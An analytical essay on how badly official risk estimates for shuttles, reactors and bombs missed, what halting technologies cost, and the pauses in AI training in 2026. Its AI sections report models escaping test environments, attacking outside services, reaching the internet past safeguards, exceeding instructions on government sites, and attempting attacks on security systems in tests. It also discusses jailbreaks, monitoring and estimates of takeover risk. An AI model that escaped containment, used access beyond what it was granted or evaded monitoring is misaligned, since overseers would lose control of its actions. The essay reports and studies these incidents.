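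NASA's published odds later drifted in the same way. The New York Times (2005) reported that officials put the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then at 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, in 1998, 1 in 254. Some of the improvement was real. But in the late 1990s, at about the time of its most optimistic estimate, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank, and more pieces broke off and struck the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam destroyed *Columbia*.

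### How many reactors should have melted?

If a reactor loses its cooling, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, estimated for the American government that the fuel would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation per reactor. The team used fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work back through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers then estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures. According to a history hosted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the method was good at revealing unexpected weaknesses. But the final odds were realistic only if the engineers had enough data and could imagine every important way a melt could begin, and no commercial plant had yet had such an accident.

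By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with melted fuel: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues calculate

3 accidents / 15,080 reactor-years ≈ 1 in 5,000

which is four times the Rasmussen rate. At that rate, the world should have had about 0.75 accidents, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. The Rasmussen figure therefore looks too low, though bad luck is not out of the question.

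The observed accident rate depends on what one counts. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five. (Benjamin and colleagues mistakenly mention two reactors and a fuel storage pool.) After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting analysed past accidents and estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years.

| What is counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Times the Rasmussen rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents up to 2012 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
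| Melted reactors up to 2012 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Rose and Sweeting's count | 1 in 3,704 | 5 |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only accidents from causes the analysts had considered | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

Counting the Fukushima reactors separately makes the forecast look much worse, but one tsunami disabled all three, so they are not independent evidence. Including military reactors would add many more accidents, and WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, cites a count of about 20 core melts since the early 1950s. That count fairly measures how often people have lost control of reactors, but Rasmussen's team was estimating the risk for American commercial plants. Chernobyl, a Soviet design, is an awkward case for the same reason.

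*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* measures accidents by their cost instead of counting meltdowns, and finds more than three times as many accidents as studies that use the official international scale. This gives statisticians more data, but a very expensive repair may be weak evidence about the odds of a meltdown.

The last row of the table excludes Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and without them the forecast looks quite accurate. Benjamin and colleagues argue that poor control-room instruments led to the first accident and that operators caused the second through actions that existing risk analyses did not cover. This helps explain the error but is a weak defence of the forecast, because people living near a reactor need to know the chance of a meltdown from any cause.

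In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) goes further, concluding that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high level of confidence, even if safety standards have varied. The Rasmussen figure alone does not fail that badly, judging by the 4% above. The American regulator, the NRC, rejects such comparisons altogether. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe a project that a commissioner started because he thought they oversimplified. They stress that the NRC never relies on calculated odds alone. The regulator is right that a worldwide average is a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant, but a plant's own calculation will also leave out anything its engineers failed to foresee.

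It is unclear how much the industry has learned. The rate fell from 1 in 2,000 in the early years to 1 in 5,000 by 2012, which suggests progress, but Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. Either view is hard to refute with only three accidents.

### A wave of 15.7 metres

Benjamin and colleagues class Fukushima as a known risk that happened to come true. In 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast. In 2008 engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), applied that warning to Fukushima and calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's official design height for a tsunami was 5.7 metres, and its reactor buildings stood only about 10 metres above the sea.

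That July Sakae Muto, a senior executive, decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the assumptions before the company built any defences. He considered the panel's warning unreliable, and other experts also doubted it. A sea wall would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and cut off the power for cooling.

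TEPCO had some reason to ask for more study, but it kept the reactors running without extra protection while the study went on. In 2012 the company's internal reform group admitted that managers had also feared new safety measures would alarm local people, who might conclude that the plant was unsafe and demand its closure. The possibility of a halt had made the company less willing to take precautions.

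Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive in March 2025. The courts doubted that the 2008 calculation was reliable enough to require the company to shut the plant. A sea wall based on that calculation might not have worked, because the real earthquake was far larger and sent the water in from a different direction. Waterproof rooms for the backup generators would have been cheaper and might have saved the reactors even if the wall had failed.

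### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so because its designers at Los Alamos made one mistaken assumption about its fuel. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 breaks up when a neutron hits it and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected the more common form, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions.

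Fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that year. The designers had left out a reaction, so a more careful lithium-6 calculation would not have prevented the error. Konopinski and his colleagues had guarded against part of this problem in LA-602 by deliberately exaggerating the reactions they feared, whereas the Bravo team was trying to predict what would happen.

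### What it cost to stop afterwards

Some technologies were halted only after an accident, despite earlier warnings. NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months after *Challenger* and for nearly two and a half years after *Columbia*. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the changes made during these pauses cut the risk of flying by about 40% after *Challenger* and 35% after *Columbia*. However, the board that investigated *Columbia* found that NASA had never fixed the organisational problems behind the *Challenger* accident.

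Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors in 2010. After Fukushima, it closed eight of them and set closing dates for the rest, and the last three shut down in April 2023. In 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants had replaced much of the lost electricity and that their pollution was killing about 1,100 more people a year. They estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The version they published in 2022 lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

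Closing reactors while still burning coal is hard to justify, as a rough calculation shows. Germany had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017. At the observed rate of one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, those ten would average one accident every 500 years. In that time, pollution from the coal burned in their place would kill 550,000 people at 1,100 deaths a year, far more than mainstream estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll. The comparison is too harsh on the closures, because Germany won't burn coal for 500 years and an accident can also force people off their land for decades. Still, replacing coal first would have saved many lives.

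After the Fukushima accident, Japan's reactors closed one after another for inspection and stayed closed. None ran for almost two years from September 2013. The government estimated that the extra imported fuel cost about 3.6 trillion yen in the 2013 financial year. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that at least 1,280 people died as a result in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. Officials have attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

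Japan's shutdown was temporary for many of its reactors. A new regulator wrote stricter rules in 2013, and plants that met them could restart. In February 2025 the government dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible, and in January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first restart since the accident. That same month, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called his country's nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake, but workers were already dismantling the plants.

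American companies didn't start building any new reactors from 1978 to 2013. *AI Impacts' Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this to regulations that kept tightening until new plants were no longer profitable. The halt began the year before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have been the original cause. In 1973, officials had predicted that reactors would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth.

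### Do these errors apply to dangers that can occur only once?

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents had exposed its main causes. Other rockets followed a similar pattern. Benjamin and colleagues' figures for 15 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1995 that flew at least five times show that 28% of each system's first five launches failed on average, compared with about 7% of all launches. On the rockets they examined most closely, the risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each flaw once it became apparent.

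Official odds are least reliable for the first few uses of a new machine, and if the danger is extinction, the first failure may leave nobody to learn from it. Smaller signs of trouble, such as the several O-ring problems before the *Challenger* disaster, can still help if people treat them as warnings.

One remedy is to add a margin to the official odds. In the 2014 version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the risks analysts had missed or underrated were commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. They suggest adding up to nine times the known risk for new technology built in a great hurry. This seems sensible for rockets and reactors, but it assumes that hidden risks are proportional to calculated ones. If a panel puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion, even the largest margin raises it to only one in 100 million. Ord and colleagues' formula shows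 that a flaw in the panel's reasoning could add far more. The shuttle managers' figure would have needed to rise more than a thousandfold to match what happened.

The lessons also apply better to some dangers than to others. Work with dangerous viruses, like running a reactor, depends on equipment, procedures and tired people. Fouchier multiplied the benefits of his precautions much as reactor analysts combine the failure rates of parts, so his estimate deserves the same suspicion. Whether a collider can make a dangerous strangelet depends mostly on physics, and an operator's mistake can't cause one. Castle Bravo is a better comparison for colliders, since its physicists overlooked a real reaction, but they had no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, which had already produced similar collisions in nature.

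Governments also appoint commissions to study disasters such as a shuttle explosion, but rarely to study why a feared accident did not happen, so the known errors are probably weighted towards optimism. The Apollo programme is an exception, because its forecasts were too pessimistic. Jones reports that a NASA analysis gave its missions a less than 5% chance of success, and that another forecast was that 30 astronauts would die in space for every three who returned. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded, and every crew that left the ground came home. If each attempt had had a 5% chance, the odds of so many successes would have been about one in ten million. By that measure, the NASA analysis was even further from the truth than the shuttle managers' estimates.

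The forecast may have been reasonable when NASA made it. Three astronauts had died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967, and fear of more deaths drove an intense effort to make the spacecraft safer. But NASA's administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the analysis. Jones argues that Apollo's success then persuaded NASA that such calculations were too pessimistic and that careful design was enough. The agency later built the shuttle without a way for its crew to escape during launch.

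## When have AI systems been held back over catastrophic risk?

AI companies have withheld models from the public since 2019, but they seem to have first interrupted training over a safety fear in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer and much more of it for 11 days from late September. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In June the American government had forced two Anthropic models off the market, one of them for 19 days. These were all pauses, and the companies mostly judged for themselves when it was safe to resume. They had no official estimate of the odds of disaster, whereas NASA had one for the shuttle, though it was a poor one.

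### Promises to stop

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full version to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody expected GPT-2 to kill thousands of people, so the risk was not catastrophic, but companies returned to staged release in 2026 for models they considered far more dangerous.

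In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter warned of losing control of civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. Berg's 1974 letter had worked partly because its signatories were giving up their own experiments. Few of the 2023 signatories were training models at or near the most capable level of the time, so they were mostly asking other people to stop.

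Some AI companies have made conditional pause commitments, which are weaker than an outright pause. The developer promises to stop if a stated capability appears before stated safeguards do. Anthropic adopted such a commitment in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Such promises let people who disagree about the odds of disaster agree on what should trigger a stop. But each company decides whether its own trigger has been reached, and it can rewrite its promise.

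Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

That could be true if the rivals are close behind and less careful. Much the same reasoning kept the Manhattan Project going in 1942, when its scientists feared a German bomb. But in a race, some competitor will nearly always be willing to continue, so a promise with this exception would rarely require anyone to stop. Nine months later, Anthropic itself chose to delay training while its rivals carried on, though it had given up its obligation to pause.

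### Models for selected customers

The table lists the main holds of 2026.

| Start | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a more guarded version came out | Stronger protection against misuse | Anthropic, with outside testers |
| 12 June, US government | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 14 days for selected Mythos users, 19 for Fable | Settling the government's security concerns | The government |
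| 26 June, OpenAI, at the government's request | General release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Weeks, by OpenAI's forecast | A government testing period | The government and OpenAI |
| Summer, OpenAI | Some training, including the largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Tighter security and better evidence about the models' behaviour | OpenAI |
| September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Closing a security gap and further testing | OpenAI |
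| 30 November, Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety by January | Anthropic |

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic warned that hackers could use it against critical computer networks around the world. The company gave the model only to partners in a security programme called Project Glasswing. This restriction cost Anthropic some ordinary sales but did not slow development. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as its new Mythos 5 but more safeguards.

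Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, received on 12 June, covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

The order did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. After watching a demonstration, it said that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models, because no company can prevent every jailbreak. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered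 export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that the company's reckless response to the government's concerns had damaged trust and led to the order.

Outside experts mostly doubted the government's case. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said "pretty much nobody" in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. On 26 June officials let just over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable, the safer version, stayed off, which makes some sense because anyone could use it. But the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so it is hard to tell how much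 of the order was about danger.

Fable returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to show federal authorities its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request, without an order, although it said the model did not cross its own risk threshold. It said this kind of government control should not become "the long-term default".

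### OpenAI stops training, twice

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked four services as well as the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though the Associated Press dates the pause to July.

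OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework committed the company to holding back development of such a model until it had suitable safeguards. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which its 2025 version defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may be the first company to slow down because of a conditional commitment to pause, although the July attack had already given it a strong reason to do so.

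The stop covered only part of the company's work, and OpenAI said it was not a pause on all research, training or products. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while the company used smaller runs to test the new safeguards and gather more evidence of "alignment", the tendency of a model to do what people intend. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

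OpenAI described the cost as great but gave no total. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites expert estimates that investigating the July attack cost $4 million to $15 million in computing, but that figure leaves out the delay to research. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the attack, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the new protections were adequate.

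The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. The company tested whether models given very hard hacking exercises would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

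These are large improvements, but considerable risk remains. Astra failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, so the company still depended on other layers of protection. A score of zero only sets an upper limit on the risk, as with the clean accident records in the bird flu dispute. After 300 tests with no attempts, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

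On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised most paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI first said that the model might be critically dangerous. The model's strongest hacking abilities stayed restricted to a small group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

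The next stop came the same month, after an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's restrictions and reached the public internet on 20 September. OpenAI ended that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Before restarting, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then test the system further by attacking it, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days.

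Condon (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause with other incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon probably makes this connection because OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing those incidents only hours before it announced the pause. In its own report, OpenAI gives the escape on 20 September as the reason for the pause.

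OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In August it had described new controls designed so that no single breach would open a path to the internet. An agent found a path 23 days after the largest run restarted. Ord and colleagues' formula has a term for this kind of failure, in which the safety argument itself is flawed. The incident did little harm, and OpenAI responded with a much broader stop than in the summer. But OpenAI alone decided that the August safeguards were sufficient, and it also judged the September repairs. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

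### Six weeks at Anthropic

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January, or later if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the delay did not follow an accident and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

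Anthropic planned to use the delay to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. (The headline is misleading, because Anthropic had delayed the model's training and had not yet built anything to release.) Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown.

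Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that reckoning, the delay used up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had recently estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace held and all work stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Most work continued, because the delay applied only to pretraining one model.

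Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). During the wait, the company will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the company's trial. Two weeks might be enough to notice an obvious fault in a new model, but it seems short for finding a subtle one, especially if the model behaves well in tests.

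Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had begun trading 11 days earlier, after a record $81 billion offering. One day's trading is little evidence of what the delay will cost the company, but it weakens the common claim that a listed company cannot afford to slow down.

### What governments could stop

The June order showed that the American government could take a finished model off the market at a few hours' notice. The order used export controls, which regulate what foreigners may obtain. These controls are poorly suited to stopping a company from training a model on its own computers, and the government has not used them for that.

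The US government has usually negotiated. An executive order of 2 June set up a review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but in July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were choosing which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

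The rules of this review were still secret months later. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law or oversight. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

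Trump has shown no interest in a general slowdown. In late September, just after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

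Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors could not order a company to stop, but they could check whether it had met its own conditions for restarting, which no outsider is known to have done for OpenAI's pauses.

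Some members of Congress want to create that power. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI systems far more capable than people. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). Other lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. Amodei's proposal would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless their safety had improved to match. None of these had become law by early December.

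The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it refuses. Like the American order in June, this power concerns what companies sell. It would do little about a model that was dangerous while still inside the laboratory, which was the concern behind OpenAI's two pauses.

### Beside Compton's three in a million

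If Pearl Buck quoted him correctly, Arthur Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project had its chance of destroying the world been greater than three in a million. AI researchers commonly put the risk from AI thousands of times higher. In a late 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

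A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, compared with 24,000 at Compton's limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Compton was talking about a single explosion and the researchers about all future AI. But even if the 5% were spread evenly over 1,000 training runs, each run would carry a risk of 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit. In practice, the most capable models would probably carry most of the risk, which strengthens the case for pausing those runs.

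The AI figures also rest on much weaker evidence than even the disputed numbers for viruses. Lipsitch and Fouchier could argue over accident records, and the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could calculate how fast a fireball loses energy. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, so the estimates are informed opinions, and people who work on AI may be more inclined than others to think it powerful. Still, the median researcher's 5% would have to be too high by a factor of nearly 17,000 for the risk to fall under Compton's limit.

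Amodei now rejects the idea of a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he never saw building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He is right that careful work can change the odds, as it could not have changed whether nitrogen burns. But the odds can still be estimated, just as insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash even though it depends on how he drives. Someone deciding whether to allow a training run needs to know how likely disaster is given the precautions companies will probably take, including the ones they will get wrong.

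Others have warned of extinction without estimating its probability. In July more than 1,300 people from AI laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. SmarterX quotes one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, as writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement had many signatories who were building the systems they were worried about.

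### Too small, self-serving or unnecessary?

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement four days later. Anthropic's position was reasonable in principle, because good safeguards make a conditional pause unnecessary. But its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, so its safeguards were open to doubt too. By November it had decided to slow down even though there had been no new incident, which suggests that its August position was too confident.

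Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that test, 11 days could be long enough and six months too short, but somebody has to judge when the standard has been met. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine but expected market pressure to influence how long such pauses last. He also said the company might have lost more researchers if it had not paused.

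In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the standard itself, calling Anthropic's idea of good practice "still woefully inadequate". Amodei defends the company's work at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that they also copy its speed. If the best available safety practice isn't good enough for superintelligence, spreading it doesn't justify hastening everyone's progress. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly. Both points make it harder to justify staying in front.

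Some critics think the proposals mainly serve the company. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf believes that Amodei is sincerely worried but argues that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf writes that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt tests that it already runs. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but a rule that helps its author can still be a good one. The biologists at Asilomar also preferred controls they could accept, and the residents of Cambridge largely endorsed them.

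Karpf's criticism of how anyone would verify the promises is stronger. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators, including METR, to work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Banks have similar supervisors, but the law requires them. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators either to depend on money from people invested in Anthropic or to earn far less than the staff they work beside and eventually apply for jobs there. An invited group can publish uncomfortable findings, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but that doesn't show it could make the company stop. Amodei seems to accept part of the point, since he calls in his November essay for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

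He still opposes a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". This new promise depends only on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the policy Anthropic abandoned in February tied a stop to what its models could do.

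## How often have institutions halted, and what set those cases apart?

Critics feared that each of twelve non-AI projects, from the first atomic bomb test to mirror life, could cause a catastrophe. Seven of the twelve stopped for a time, and three of those had not resumed by late 2026. The twelve are not a random sample, so they only weakly support an estimate that the next such project would have about a 57% chance of stopping at all and about a 29% chance of staying stopped. A clearer finding is that all five projects that went ahead had a costly machine or weapon ready to use, while none of the seven that stopped did.

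### Collections of restraint

Three earlier collections cover cases in which people held a technology back. They are a good source of explanations, but they can't show how often this happens because they don't count the projects that went ahead.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the strictest definition. A case counts if someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related work. Their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three cases they investigated and eleven plausible ones they did not, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

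Of the three cases they investigated, the researchers valued solar geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. They valued the nuclear power that some countries rejected at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third case is challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. An estimated $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives were lost by not using them during the COVID-19 pandemic, though the objection to such trials concerns the volunteers, not catastrophe.

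Rick Korzekwa concluded from these cases that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them (AI Impacts, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, first published in 2023 as *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*). Regulators lean towards refusal because they are blamed for bad approvals but get little credit for good ones. Scientists have the most influence early on. A taboo kept papers on geoengineering to one or two a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, broke it. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year.

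Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a large country would gain on the order of $10 billion a year from geoengineering, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the global benefit. Forgoing that gain takes much less restraint than the trillions in the list suggest.

Matthijs Maas searched much more broadly, compiling about 160 candidate cases with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it would carry over to AI. He said that many of them needed further study. The examples in his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) range from a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms to English sawmills that nobody mechanised for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had forbidden it. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than self-interest would predict.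 Some of his examples are weaker than they look. He includes Teller's 10,000-megaton bomb and attributes the end of the nuclear ramjet missile to risk and treaty commitments, but both were dropped mainly because other weapons were more useful.

Maas gives a total for one of his examples, counting roughly 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. AI Impacts counts about ten countries with such weapons, which implies that governments dropped 21 to 28 programmes, or around 70%. That share is high, but it includes programmes that never got beyond discussion, and a country that gives up its own bomb does not stop others from building one.

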